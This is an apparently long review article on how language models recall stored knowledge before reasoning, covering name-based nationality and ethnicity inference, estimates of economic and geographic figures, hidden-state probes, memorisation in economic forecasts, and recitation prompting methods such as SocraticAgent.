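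- Natalie Cook could come from any English-speaking country. The method answered Australian, and the best-known Natalie Cook is the Australian who won Olympic gold in beach volleyball in 2000.

Another name on the list fits Inoshita's explanation better. The Haitian composer Carmen Brouard shares her surname with the Haitian poet Carl Brouard, so the model could have reached the answer through a true namesake.

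The failures are mixed too. If the model had relied on recognition alone, it would have labelled Guy Joseph Bonnet, a general in Haiti's early years, as Haitian. The method labelled Olo Brown as Australian, but he was born in Samoa and played rugby for New Zealand. His correct label is Samoan, and "New Zealander" is not an option, so recognising him might have done more harm than good.

The model can't have recognized everyone, since it recalled nobody for 17% to 18% of the names (about 1,300 people), although all of them have Wikipedia pages. Inoshita also selected these eight successes and nine failures from several hundred, so they illustrate that recognition is possible but don't measure how often it happens.

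Park's classifier shows how large such an effect can be. It was right 55.1% of the time on Wikipedia names that it had not seen in training. When Ming and colleagues ran the released version on Wikipedia names, it scored 95.8%, but they marked the result as invalid for comparison because its training data had included those names. On academics' names it scored 46.7%. The released package also looks names up and reports complete certainty for any name it finds in Wikipedia. A language model's memory of Wikipedia is much less complete than a lookup table, so the effect on GPT-4.1-mini must be smaller, but it would still raise the score.

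### What models do with private people's names

Recognition matters in practice because the uses Inoshita has in mind, such as customer analysis and demographic research, mostly involve people without a Wikipedia page. For them the model can recall only namesakes. If the namesakes it recalls for an Algerian customer are mostly French footballers, its prediction could be worse than if it had been asked directly.

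Models can infer a good deal from private people's names when asked directly. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) gave GPT-4.1-mini the full names of 10,000 voters in Florida and 10,000 in North Carolina, and asked it to choose one of four racial groups for each. It got 69.7% right in Florida and 72.9% in North Carolina, compared with 25% for random guessing. It also identified the right one of seven religious sects for 44.8% of 3,500 Lebanese voters from a register that is not online, compared with 14% for guessing.

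In the same paper, accuracy was higher for public figures than for less prominent people. In India, some seats in parliament are reserved for members of Scheduled Castes or Scheduled Tribes. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, correctly classified 129 of the 130 MPs from these seats by group, but 57.0% of elected village heads in Rajasthan. The comparison is loose, since the village heads' test had four categories instead of two, and Dasanaike notes that names in Rajasthan carry few consistent signs of caste. But the MPs' constituencies are public record, and a model that recognises an MP does not need to infer the group from the name.

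PPC Land's *Your name tells GPT-4o more about you than you think* (2026) describes a study that found little sign that the model recognised ordinary people. In the study, 303 EU residents checked what GPT-4o produced about them from their names alone. People with rare names should be easier to recognise because fewer others share them, yet the guesses about them were slightly less accurate (45.6%) than those about people with common names (50.0%). The gap was larger between participants who thought their name hinted at their national background (50.3%) and those who did not (28.4%). Accuracy was also higher for details that participants had made visible online (60.8%) than for those they had not (32.2%). This fits recognition better, but it may partly reflect the kind of detail people share, since sex is easier to guess than a date of birth.

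These results all come from asking directly. They show that GPT-4.1-mini can make a decent guess without recognizing the person, but they don't show whether recalling namesakes first improves the guess for someone who isn't famous.

### Settling the question

The easiest test would need no new data. The model writes out the full name of everyone it recalls, so Inoshita could count how often the test name itself appears on the list. Removing those entries and repeating the vote would give the accuracy from namesakes other than the test person. The check is imperfect, because the model may recall one John Smith in place of another, but it would take an afternoon if the outputs still exist.

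A stronger test would shuffle the names, pairing one Uruguayan's first name with another's surname and discarding any combination that belongs to a known person. This keeps the clues in the names but leaves the model no known person to recall. If the namesake method beats the direct question by G points on real names and by G′ points on shuffled ones, then G′/G is roughly the share of the gain that comes from namesakes.

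The most useful test for practice would run both methods on private people whose nationality is reasonably certain. Sebo (2023), in *How well does NamSor perform in predicting the country of origin*, shows one way to find them. To test NamSor, a commercial name classifier, Sebo collected 88,699 authors of medical papers from 22 countries with a migrant share below 2.5%. An author's university is a far better guide to their origin in those countries than in the United States, and few of these authors are likely to have a Wikipedia page. But choosing such countries leaves out the names of migrants, which are among the hardest to classify.

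### One small model and one task

Inoshita tested the namesake method only with GPT-4.1-mini, and says that smaller or open models may know too few famous people for it to work. Stronger models may not need it. Dasanaike found that Gemini 3 Flash scored 82.8% on Florida voters' full names when asked directly, 13 points above GPT-4.1-mini. That gap is more than twice the gain from recall in Inoshita's test. The wording of a direct question can matter almost as much as recall did. Six versions of the prompt scored between 75.7% and 81.3% on 300 Florida voters, though with so few voters part of that spread is chance.

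Inoshita also expects the approach to work for other tasks, such as guessing a company's industry, a product's country of origin or a place's climate from its name, but has not tried any of them. A test on companies from Wikipedia would have the same ambiguity, because the model could recall the company itself.

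## Estimating figures about places, firms and economies

When the answer is a number, such as a county's unemployment rate or a firm's total assets, a model can be slightly wrong or wildly wrong, so researchers score how close its estimates come. Pearson's r² is the share of the variation in the true figures that a straight-line fit on the estimates accounts for. Spearman's ρ looks only at order. If dᵢ is the gap between place i's rank in the estimates and its rank in the true figures, then for n places without ties

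ρ = 1 − 6 · Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

The rank correlation ρ is 1 when the estimates are in exactly the right order and about 0 when they are unrelated to the truth. A model that doubled every figure would still score 1.

### Coordinates, addresses and nearby places

In *GeoLLM*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2023) asked models to rate locations for population density, wealth and other features on a scale from 0.0 to 9.9. Their basic prompt gave only latitude and longitude. The full prompt added the address and the ten nearest named places, with their distances and directions, all taken from the public map OpenStreetMap. For a point in midtown Manhattan, GPT-3.5 rated population density at 5.2 with the basic prompt and at 9.0, the correct value, with the full one.

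The prompt in this test included map data, and the models first had extra training on 100 to 10,000 points with known answers, so the test was neither closed-book nor zero-shot. The table gives r² for population density after training on 1,000 points.

| What the prompt contained | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinates only | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
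| Address only | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Nearby places only | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| All three | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.41 |

The map text is informative on its own, since ten named places within 1.4 km of a point are a sign of a dense city. To measure how informative, Manvi and colleagues trained ordinary statistical models on the same information. The best reached 0.42, even with a small language model converting the place names into numbers. The rest of GPT-3.5's lead presumably comes from what it had stored about places like Hell's Kitchen. On household wealth in 48 countries, GPT-3.5 reached 0.75 after training on 10,000 points, compared with 0.55 for a method that used satellite images of lights at night.

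The place names seem to have let the model use what it had stored, but the researchers supplied those names. Manvi and colleagues found that models struggle to work out where a pair of coordinates is, so a model that had to recall the nearby places itself would often have recalled places near the wrong location.

A year later, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, dropped the extra training. They kept the map text and added three sentences explaining the task. GPT-4 Turbo's ratings correlated with infant mortality (ρ = 0.83), population density (ρ = 0.76), and temperature and rainfall (ρ = 0.82 for each). The errors clustered by region. For example, the models consistently ranked places in Africa and India too low for population density, although they could give the populations of those areas when asked.

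The ratings improved when the researchers replaced the model's most probable answer with a weighted average, Σ d · p(d), where p(d) is the probability the model gave to each possible first digit d. GPT-4 Turbo's ρ for population density rose from 0.76 to 0.84, and GPT-3.5's for temperature rose from 0.70 to 0.89, so the probabilities contained information that the single rating left out.

### Estimating the neighbours first

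To apply recall-then-reason to numerical estimates, a model could list similar towns and their figures from memory, then estimate the target town's figure by comparing the town with them. A brief search found no study that tests this directly.

The closest procedure is from *GeoGR^2* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which tested it on cities and other locations around the world. The model first scores each location separately. For each location, the program then picks the ten nearest others, and the model picks up to five more that it considers informative. The model revises its score using its earlier scores for these locations and some climate data from an outside source. The program repeats this for two or three rounds. The table shows ρ before and after the revisions.

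| Model | Infant mortality | GDP | Temperature | Rainfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.445 → 0.747 | 0.512 → 0.653 | 0.462 → 0.622 | 0.594 → 0.694 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.820 → 0.834 | 0.620 → 0.644 | 0.478 → 0.563 | 0.793 → 0.813 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.870 → 0.879 | 0.522 → 0.535 | 0.806 → 0.805 | 0.769 → 0.785 |

The neighbours contributed most to GPT-3.5's performance. Without the climate data, it still reached 0.705 on infant mortality and did about as well as before on the other three tasks.

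Gemini 3 Flash, the newest model in the test, gained at most 0.016. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the number of rounds after seeing the scores on the full data, and that choice alone could produce a gain of this size. GPT-3.5's large gains may partly reflect a poor start. Its first scores for infant mortality had a ρ of 0.445, whereas in the 2024 study GPT-3.5 got 0.78 from a single prompt. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different places, but the revised ρ of 0.747 is no better than the single-prompt result.

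The best evidence for the method with a strong model comes from a smaller experiment, in which Gemini 3 Flash estimated the infant mortality rate itself instead of a score out of ten. Its ρ rose from 0.894 to 0.926 and its average error fell by 12%. Before any revision, asking for the rate also worked better than asking for a score.

Tang and colleagues offer a proof that consulting neighbours reduces error, but it assumes that the errors in different places are independent. If each estimate's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation r, the average of k errors has variance

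σ² · (r + (1 − r)/k)

With 15 neighbours and r = 0, this is about 0.07σ². With r = 0.5 it is 0.53σ², and more neighbours would barely lower it. The regional clusters in the 2024 study suggest that r is well above zero. Tang and colleagues' results also suggest this, since every model overestimated China's GDP and the revisions reduced the error without removing it. If a model is wrong about a whole region, its neighbouring estimates will mostly share the error.

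### Reading a figure from a model's internal states

Before a model chooses its next word, it computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token at each layer. In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) tested whether hidden states contain better estimates than the figures the model writes. Their data covered 3,142 US counties, 1,986 listed US firms, and regions in the EU, Germany and the UK.

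They gave the model an unfinished sentence such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". The number it wrote next is the stated figure. They also saved the hidden state at the last word, taken from the 25th of the model's 32 layers. In their main model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, this is a list hᵢ of 4,096 numbers for each county i. They then looked for weights w and a constant b that turn the list into the true figure yᵢ by minimising

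Σᵢ (yᵢ − b − w · hᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

The second term penalises large weights. Without it, the formula would fit the training counties perfectly, because there are more weights than counties, but could be useless elsewhere. For a new county the estimate is b + w · h. Llama does not change; only this formula, called a linear readout or linear probe, is trained. Buckmann and colleagues trained it on the counties of some states and tested it on the counties of others, so that it could not just learn each state's average.

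The table compares ρ for the two kinds of estimate.

| Figure | Stated by the model | Linear readout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Population, US counties | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Unemployment rate, US counties | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| GDP per person, US counties | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Mortgages at least 90 days overdue, US counties | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Businesses per 100,000 people, US counties | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| Total assets, US firms | 0.81 | 0.93 |
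| Price-to-book ratio, US firms | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Burglaries per 100,000 people, EU regions | −0.43 | 0.62 |

The model's own answer is as good as the readout for figures that appear all over the internet, but the readout is usually far better for obscure ones. The model's stated figures for obscure quantities cluster on a few values, as if it were repeating a typical number. With only 50 labelled examples, the readout already beat the stated figures on nearly every variable.

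Letting the model reason first did not close the gap. Buckmann and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5, an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters, with QwQ, a reasoning model built from it. QwQ did much better on the three county figures where Qwen 2.5 was worst, but it was not consistently better, and the readout beat both models on most variables. QwQ wrote a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, compared with 8 for Qwen 2.5. Recalling a comparable figure helps only if that figure is right, and QwQ's recall was inconsistent. When asked about overdue mortgages in Atlantic County, New Jersey, it tried to start from the national rate, which it put at 3–4% in one place and around 1.8% in another.

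Another approach came closer to a linear readout, doing about as well. According to Buckmann and colleagues, Li and colleagues (2024) had a language model name features that should predict a city's figure and then write down values for them. A separate statistical model, trained on known cities, used those values to make the estimate. The language model's recalled facts were evidently useful, but the experiment does not show that it could have combined them itself.

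### Whether the model knows the number

Buckmann and colleagues conclude that language models "know more than they say". The readout's success does not establish this on its own, because the readout was trained on the true answers. Suppose the hidden state for a county records only that the county is rural, southern and poor. From a few dozen counties with known mortgage data, the readout can learn that such counties have more overdue mortgages, and it will then rank new counties well even if the model has stored no mortgage figures.

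Several of Buckmann and colleagues' results fit this explanation:

- The readout does not reproduce exact values, whereas the model's stated populations are exactly right for many counties.
- For US firms, a hidden state taken after the firm's name alone worked about as well for most variables as one taken after the full sentence. The readout was apparently drawing on a general description of the firm.
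- A readout trained on other variables and applied to a new one usually did worse than the stated figures. If hidden states held numbers in a common format, it should have carried over.
- A readout trained on the populations of US states ranked counties by population worse than chance, even though Llama can state those populations accurately. A model from another family, Microsoft's Phi, did not have this problem.

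One experiment supports their conclusion. Buckmann and colleagues trained a small neural network on the model's hidden states, using true figures for the other variables but only the model's own stated figures for the target. The network's estimates were more accurate than those stated figures by 7.2 percentage points on average, and true target values cannot explain the gain because the network saw none. It probably averaged out errors in the stated figures across similar places. If so, the model holds more information about a place than it gives in any single answer, though that information could still be a general impression of the place.

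*Inside-Out* (2025) sets a stricter standard for hidden knowledge than a good correlation. Under its definition, a model has hidden knowledge if an internal function ranks answers more accurately than any function of the model's visible output. In 9% of questions, the internal score ranked the right answer first although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Those questions concern facts, which are harder to infer from a general impression than a county's mortgage arrears.

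Controlled training could separate stored figures from inferred ones. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) uses small models trained from scratch to compare countries by area or GDP and people by birth year. However, the models are tested on the same countries and people they were trained on, as commercial models are, so they could memorise the comparisons instead of working from the underlying figures.

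### Forecasts of a past the model has read about

Stored figures cause a different problem in forecasting. Economists often test a model by asking it to predict, say, GDP growth in 2015 from the news of 2014, but if the model's training text runs to 2023, that text probably includes the outcome. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) tested a version of GPT-4o whose knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends, was October 2023.

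GPT-4o was given only the name of a series and a date, and asked for the value. The table shows its average absolute error before and after the cutoff.

| Series | January 1990 to September 2023 | October 2023 to February 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Inflation | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
| GDP growth | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| S&P 500, daily close | 0.61% | 16.87% |
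| S&P 500, given the two previous closes | 0.50% | 0.64% |

The later samples are small, with 17 months for unemployment and inflation and only six quarters for GDP. Unemployment also barely moved in those months, so an error of 0.26 points is not evidence of skill. The small error in the last row is also misleading, because the index rarely moves far in a day. With the two previous closes in the prompt, GPT-4o was off by only 0.64% after the cutoff, but it predicted the direction of the move correctly just 54.4% of the time, compared with 80.8% before the cutoff.

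To keep a model from using stored outcomes, researchers often tell it to ignore everything after a certain date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use nothing after 2010 and asked whether quarterly GDP growth would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010, 98.0% for later quarters up to its real knowledge cutoff, and 40% for quarters after that cutoff. The instruction evidently didn't stop the model from using stored outcomes.

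They also argue that such a test could not have settled the matter even if accuracy had dropped. The researcher wants the forecast of a model trained only on text up to 2010, but gets an answer from a model also trained on later text. A correct answer may come from skill or from memory, and a wrong one may be a real forecast or an imitation of how forecasters sounded at the time. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the answers carry no information about what the 2010 model would have said. The proof is sound as a worst case, but researchers can usually make further assumptions. Near-perfect accuracy on more than a hundred quarters is much more likely if the model is remembering than if it is forecasting well, and Lopez-Lira and colleagues rely on this when they interpret the 98.0%.

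Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, looked for signs of memory in a model's mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recalled US unemployment and inflation fairly accurately back to the Second World War, but missed many of the quarter-to-quarter swings in GDP growth. Regardless of whether the prompt requested the first published GDP figure or the revised one, its estimates mixed the two, although a forecaster at the time could not have known the revisions. Crane and colleagues found weaker recall than Lopez-Lira and colleagues did, and suggest that differences in the model or prompt may explain this. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes a statistical test of how much of a forecast's apparent accuracy depends on memorisation.

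### Hiding the names

Researchers also try to stop a model from relying on memory by removing names, dates and figures from the text they give it. Lopez-Lira and colleagues did this with the opening statements of company earnings calls. One excerpt described production delays, a large order, a retail division and a change in tax law in general terms. GPT-4o identified the company as Ethan Allen, a furniture maker, and gave the correct quarter of 2018. It identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and in more than 85% of calls by each of the seven largest technology companies in the sample. GPT-4o also named the right year from a day's undated Wall Street Journal front-page headlines 98.5% of the time for days before its training cutoff and 28.8% of the time for days after it.

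A similar doubt applies to the namesake method, where a model may recognise the person in the test instead of inferring anything from the name. Here the text itself contains clues to the company, so deleting the name is not enough. Lopez-Lira and colleagues add that a model's failure to name the company would not rule out memory, since the model could still draw on what it knows about the industry or the period.

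Masking doesn't always make forecasts look worse, however. Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model predicted stock returns within its training period better when company names were removed from the headlines. The explanation offered there is that general knowledge about a company distracted the model from the news in the headline. If so, stored knowledge can lower a score as well as inflate it, and comparing masked with unmasked text measures only the net effect.

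The cleanest test uses outcomes that nobody knows yet, so models cannot have memorised them. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) collects models' estimates of economic indicators before the official release. This evidence accumulates slowly, because a year yields only twelve monthly unemployment rates and four quarterly GDP figures.

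## Reciting knowledge first, then answering

Reciting knowledge before answering is closely related to recall-then-reason, which researchers have tried on quiz and commonsense questions since 2021. Recall-then-reason usually scores a few points higher than a single direct answer, but most of the experiments also gave the model extra attempts or training, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the recalled facts.

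### The tenth decimal of π

*Recitation-Augmented Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2022) explains the reasoning behind reciting first with the example of a student in a closed-book exam who is asked for the tenth decimal digit of π. The student has almost certainly never read that it is 5, but may well have memorised 3.1415926535, and can write that out and read off the last digit. Similarly, a language model is trained to continue passages, so writing a passage that contains the answer is closer to what it has practised than giving the answer alone.

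The first prompt shows the model a few questions, each with a paragraph that contains the answer, and the model writes a similar paragraph for a new question from memory. A second prompt gives the model this paragraph, the question and some solved examples, and the model answers. The program repeats this 20 times, sampling a new paragraph each time, and takes the most common answer.

When a question needs facts from two articles, the model writes two paragraphs in a row, so the second can build on the first. In one solved example, the question is where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The first paragraph connects the family to the Oberoi Group, and the second gives the Group's head office as New Delhi.

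The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the answer key. The direct prompts also contained four or five solved examples. PaLM and UL2 are Google models, OPT is Meta's and Codex is OpenAI's. HotpotQA is a set of questions written to require information from two Wikipedia articles.

| Question set | Model | Direct question | 20 recitations and a vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
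| Natural Questions | PaLM, 62 billion parameters | 25.8 | 28.7 |
| | UL2, 20 billion | 10.2 | 14.2 |
| | OPT, 30 billion | 15.0 | 17.8 |
| | Codex | 31.5 | 35.8 |
| TriviaQA | UL2 | 48.7 | 53.4 |
| | OPT | 45.9 | 49.0 |
| HotpotQA | PaLM | 20.5 | 26.5 |
| | UL2 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| | OPT | 16.7 | 17.8 |

### Twenty attempts against one

The table compares recitation using 20 attempts to rival methods using one. Sun and colleagues also reported a rival method with 20 attempts, ordinary chain of thought with a vote, but only on HotpotQA. It scored 23.7% with PaLM, 17.7% with UL2 and 16.9% with OPT, and recitation was still ahead by 0.9 to 2.7 points.

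On TriviaQA, their error analysis lets us calculate the accuracy of a single recitation. UL2 recited the answer and then gave it in 33.6% of attempts, and answered correctly without having recited the answer in another 12.1%. Its total accuracy was therefore 45.7%, compared with 48.7% when asked directly. The same calculation for OPT gives 42.6%, compared with 45.9%. On average, a single sampled recitation did worse than asking directly, so the whole gain came from the vote.

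The paper doesn't include the natural comparison, a vote over 20 direct answers. Voting on direct answers barely helped in Inoshita's test on names, but recitations probably vary more than direct answers do. UL2 gave the right answer to 73.2% of the TriviaQA questions in at least one of its 20 attempts, but for 19.8% of all questions the right answer lost the vote. For another 21.1%, no recitation contained the answer.

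The quality of the recitation seems to matter. UL2 answered correctly 81% of the time when its paragraph contained the answer and 21% of the time when it didn't. Some of that difference must arise because easier questions are easier both to recite for and to answer. Comparing recitations with real passages avoids this problem. Codex scored 31.5% on Natural Questions with no passage, 35.8% with its own recitations and 49.3% with the Wikipedia passage that contains the answer, so its recitations raised its score about a quarter as much as the real passages did. For UL2, the fraction was an eighth.

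A recitation can also be false and still lead to the right answer, so it may be unreliable evidence for that answer. When UL2 was asked whether the bands Local H and For Against both come from the United States, it placed Local H in San Diego, Los Angeles, Austin and Chicago in four successive recitations. At least three of these are wrong, but all four cities are American, which is enough to answer the question.

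Sun and colleagues improved the recitations further by training PaLM to name a Wikipedia page, section and paragraph before reciting the paragraph. Their method samples many of these headings, removes duplicates and has the model write each paragraph as accurately as it can. This raised the score on Natural Questions from 28.7% to 32.2%, but it required extra training on Wikipedia passages as well as prompting.

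### Notes from another model, and a single document

A year earlier, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, had GPT-3 write up to 20 short statements for each question. For a sentence about how many wings penguins have, a suitable statement is that birds have two wings and a penguin is a bird. T5, a smaller model, then answered once with each statement and once with none, and the program kept the answer that T5 gave with the highest probability:

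â = argmax_a max_m p(a | k_m, q)

Here q is the question and k_m is one of the statements. With GPT-3's statements, T5's accuracy rose from 64.1% to 72.5% on questions about everyday numbers, from 39.9% to 47.3% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test about everyday situations, and from 44.9% to 55.0% on school science. Random sentences from GPT-3 lowered the CommonsenseQA score to 21.8%, so the content of the statements mattered. But GPT-3 is a larger model than T5, so part of T5's gain came from GPT-3's knowledge. On CommonsenseQA, T5 scored even higher (51.8%) when it received GPT-3's answers instead of its statements.

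Yu, Iter and colleagues (2022) ran a cleaner test in *Generate rather than Retrieve*, with one model, one document and no vote. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, wrote a background document for each question and then answered from it, without solved examples. Its score rose from 20.9% to 28.0% on Natural Questions and from 18.6% to 24.6% on WebQuestions, another set of questions from web searches, but only from 57.5% to 59.0% on TriviaQA. Sun and colleagues suggest that quiz questions already contain many clues, which would leave a strong model less to gain from recitation. Most of the questions across the three sets need only one fact, so the document probably helps through factual priming.

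Yu and colleagues also give a formula that covers both procedures. If d is any document that the model might write, the probability of answer a is

p(a | q) = Σ_d p(a | d, q) · p(d | q)

The sum over every possible document can't be computed. A vote over 20 sampled recitations estimates which answer has the largest sum. Yu and colleagues instead use a single document, which the model writes by taking the most probable token at each step. This takes less computation, but a false statement in that document can lead to a wrong answer.

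### Marking each step as memory or reasoning

In *Disentangling Memory and Reasoning Ability in Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2024) separated recall from reasoning by training small models rather than by changing the prompt. To make the training examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o broke the solution to each question into steps, labelled each step as memory or reasoning, and turned the memory steps into factual questions. It then answered those questions separately, and its answers replaced the original memory steps. Each step in the training examples began with a special marker for memory or reasoning, and the small models learned to write these markers themselves.

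They tested the result on three question sets. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, that depend on unstated facts. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, and CommonsenseQA is the multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge from the previous experiment. The table shows the percentage of right answers for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

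| Version of the model | StrategyQA | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained, direct question | 65.9 | 63.5 | 61.6 |
| Untrained, chain of thought | 69.4 | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| Trained on GPT-4o's steps, no markers | not reported | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Trained, markers shuffled | 75.9 | 79.5 | 84.0 |
| Trained, correct markers | 78.0 | 82.3 | 86.6 |

On CommonsenseQA and TruthfulQA, training on GPT-4o's steps without markers labeling each step as memory or reasoning produced about four fifths of the gain over a direct question. The markers added 4 points on each set. Shuffled markers, which don't show which kind of step is which, added 1 to 1.5 points, so correct labels accounted for a little under 3 of the 4 points.

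Jin and colleagues take the gain from the markers as indirect confirmation that their method itself works, rather than just passing on GPT-4o's abilities to a smaller model. That is a fair reading of the 4 points the markers added, but it doesn't explain the other 15 to 21. The markers' effect is also uncertain on TruthfulQA, because the test portion has only about 160 questions and 4 points is six or seven of them. Qwen2.5, a model from Alibaba, scored 80.7% on that set without markers, 75.6% with two markers per step and 81.2% with four.

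Separating recall from reasoning makes errors easier to trace. Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the trained Llama's errors, and it attributed 98.3% of those on StrategyQA and about 79% on each of the other datasets to reasoning. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024), however, attributes more than a third of reasoning errors to failures to retrieve facts. The two results need not conflict, because Jin and colleagues had trained their model to write out the facts, which should reduce recall errors.

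### Facts a model has and facts it uses

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SocraticAgent*, try to get a similar benefit from prompts alone. They start by reporting that models know 90% to 97% of the facts a question requires but use only 57% to 64% of them unprompted. They call this difference of roughly 30 points a knowledge recall gap.

Both figures depend on a list of the facts each question requires. Yan and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B, the largest model in that family, extract these lists from the reference material of Jin and colleagues, who had used the same three question sets.

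To test whether models had the knowledge, they asked for a short definition of each fact separately, in the context of the question. Qwen2.5-72B then judged whether the definition agreed with the reference. On a single attempt, seven models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters were right 88.5% to 96.7% of the time, and the two smallest fell just short of the reported 90%. When the majority of four attempts counted, all seven scored above 95%.

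To measure use, they gave a model the whole question with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt. Another copy of a model listed the facts that appeared in the response, and the judge compared this list with the required one:

coverage = required facts that appear in the response / all required facts

They published this figure for two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. On the three question sets it ranged from 57.9% to 64.2%.

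The judge made mistakes, but they barely affect the possession figure. Yan and colleagues checked 762 of its verdicts by hand. It rejected 2.7% of the correct items and accepted 24.2% of the wrong ones. If those rates hold for the possession test, the true share t and the observed share o satisfy

o = 0.973t + 0.242(1 − t)

and Llama's observed 92.8% corresponds to a true share of about 94%.

A more serious problem is that possession and coverage measure different things. In the possession test, the model is given a concept's name and has to define it, whereas a fact counts towards coverage only if the model itself brings it up in writing. People who answer a question well leave out facts that are too obvious to state, and models may do the same. Some of the concepts in Yan and colleagues' worked example are as basic as "country" and "lead character".

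In one control, Yan and colleagues put all the required facts in the prompt, so the model had no need to recall anything. Its responses still mentioned only 67.9% to 74.4% of them. If coverage can't go much higher than that, failed recall explains between 8 and 15 points of the gap rather than 30. Yan and colleagues conclude instead that the reasoning process fails to use facts even when it has them. That may be true in some cases, but coverage doesn't show whether the model ignored a fact or used it without mentioning it.

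Calderon and colleagues provide better evidence that some gap of this kind exists. Using a stricter test, they found that leading models encode 95% to 98% of facts but fail to recall 26% to 34% when asked directly.

### List, check, answer

SocraticAgent is a fixed sequence of prompts. One of Yan and colleagues' examples is the question of whether Rurouni Kenshin, the hero of a Japanese story, is from the same country as the lead character of the video game *Nobunaga's Ambition*. The model first lists the concepts it needs, which are the story, the game, "lead character" and "country". In response to a further prompt, it criticises the list and either accepts or revises it.

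The model then explains each concept separately and criticises each explanation in the same way. In the example, it rejects its first account of Rurouni Kenshin as incomplete and adds that the hero wanders around Japan. Once the model has accepted every explanation or reached a limit on rounds, the program puts all the explanations into a final prompt with the question and an instruction to reason strictly from them.

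The table shows accuracy averaged over the three question sets, in percent. The last column shows the same model's accuracy when its prompt includes the reference facts.

| Model | Chain of thought | SocraticAgent | Reference facts supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.1 | 78.5 | 88.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 65.9 | 76.8 | 84.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 71.1 | 76.1 | 83.8 |
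| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 55.1 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 70.5 | 76.7 | 76.9 |

Gemini gained nothing from looking facts up on the web. With search switched on it scored 74.2%, slightly less than without.

With the agent, four models ranging from 1.5 to 30 billion parameters scored surprisingly close together, between 76.1% and 76.8%, although their chain-of-thought scores differed by 16 points. Yan and colleagues call the agent an equaliser and consider the smallest model's gain their most striking result. That result is also the one most in need of independent replication, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model has to write the list, the explanations and the criticism by itself.

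Another difficulty is that Yan and colleagues did not test direct questions as a baseline. Much of the gain comes from TruthfulQA, where Llama went from 52.1% with chain of thought to 71.9% with the agent. But in the results of Jin and colleagues, Llama scored 61.6% on that set when asked directly and 50.6% with chain of thought, so about half of the agent's gain there only makes up for the harm done by chain of thought. Qwen2.5 7B scored 72.6% when asked directly, higher than the agent's 69.2%. These comparisons are rough, because Jin and colleagues tested only a fifth of the questions. On StrategyQA and CommonsenseQA, the agent beat the direct scores of both models by 3 to 18 points.

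Their table also swaps two of Jin and colleagues' scores, giving the trained Llama 82.3% on StrategyQA and 78.0% on CommonsenseQA. With the scores corrected, the agent is almost level with the trained model on StrategyQA (77.4% against 78.0%) and slightly behind it on CommonsenseQA (81.1% against 82.3%).

### What the extra prompts cost

Yan and colleagues made no comparison at equal computing cost, and they report neither the number of calls to the model nor the number of tokens. The published algorithm gives a minimum. Writing and criticising the list takes two calls, each of the n concepts takes two more, and the answer takes one:

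calls = 2 + 2n + 1

The question about Rurouni Kenshin has four concepts, so answering it takes at least 11 calls, or 13 with the revision. The chain-of-thought baseline takes one call.

Two of the rival methods also use several calls. In Self-Refine, a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, and in Multi-Agent Debate, several copies discuss the question. With Llama they scored 59.3% and 59.5%, both below the single chain of thought, so extra calls alone do not guarantee a gain. The obvious way to use 11 calls is to sample 11 chains of thought and take a vote, which neither method does. The whole gain from recitation on TriviaQA came from voting, so SocraticAgent's advantage over a vote among 11 chains could be much smaller than its advantage over one chain.

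### Invented people

All of these experiments use models trained on much of the internet, so a researcher cannot know whether a model worked out an answer or repeated one from its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing 100,000 people and training small models only on their biographies. Each biography gives a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a major, an employer and the city where the person works. One invented person, Anya Briar Forger, was born on October 2, 1996 and studied communications.

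The researchers wrote five versions of each person's biography, with different wording and shuffled sentences, which helps a model attach the facts to the name. The resulting model could state birth dates almost perfectly and majors 98% of the time. The researchers then trained it further on questions about up to half of the people and tested it on the other half. It had been trained on these people's biographies but not on questions about them, so a right answer meant it had used a stored fact in a new way.

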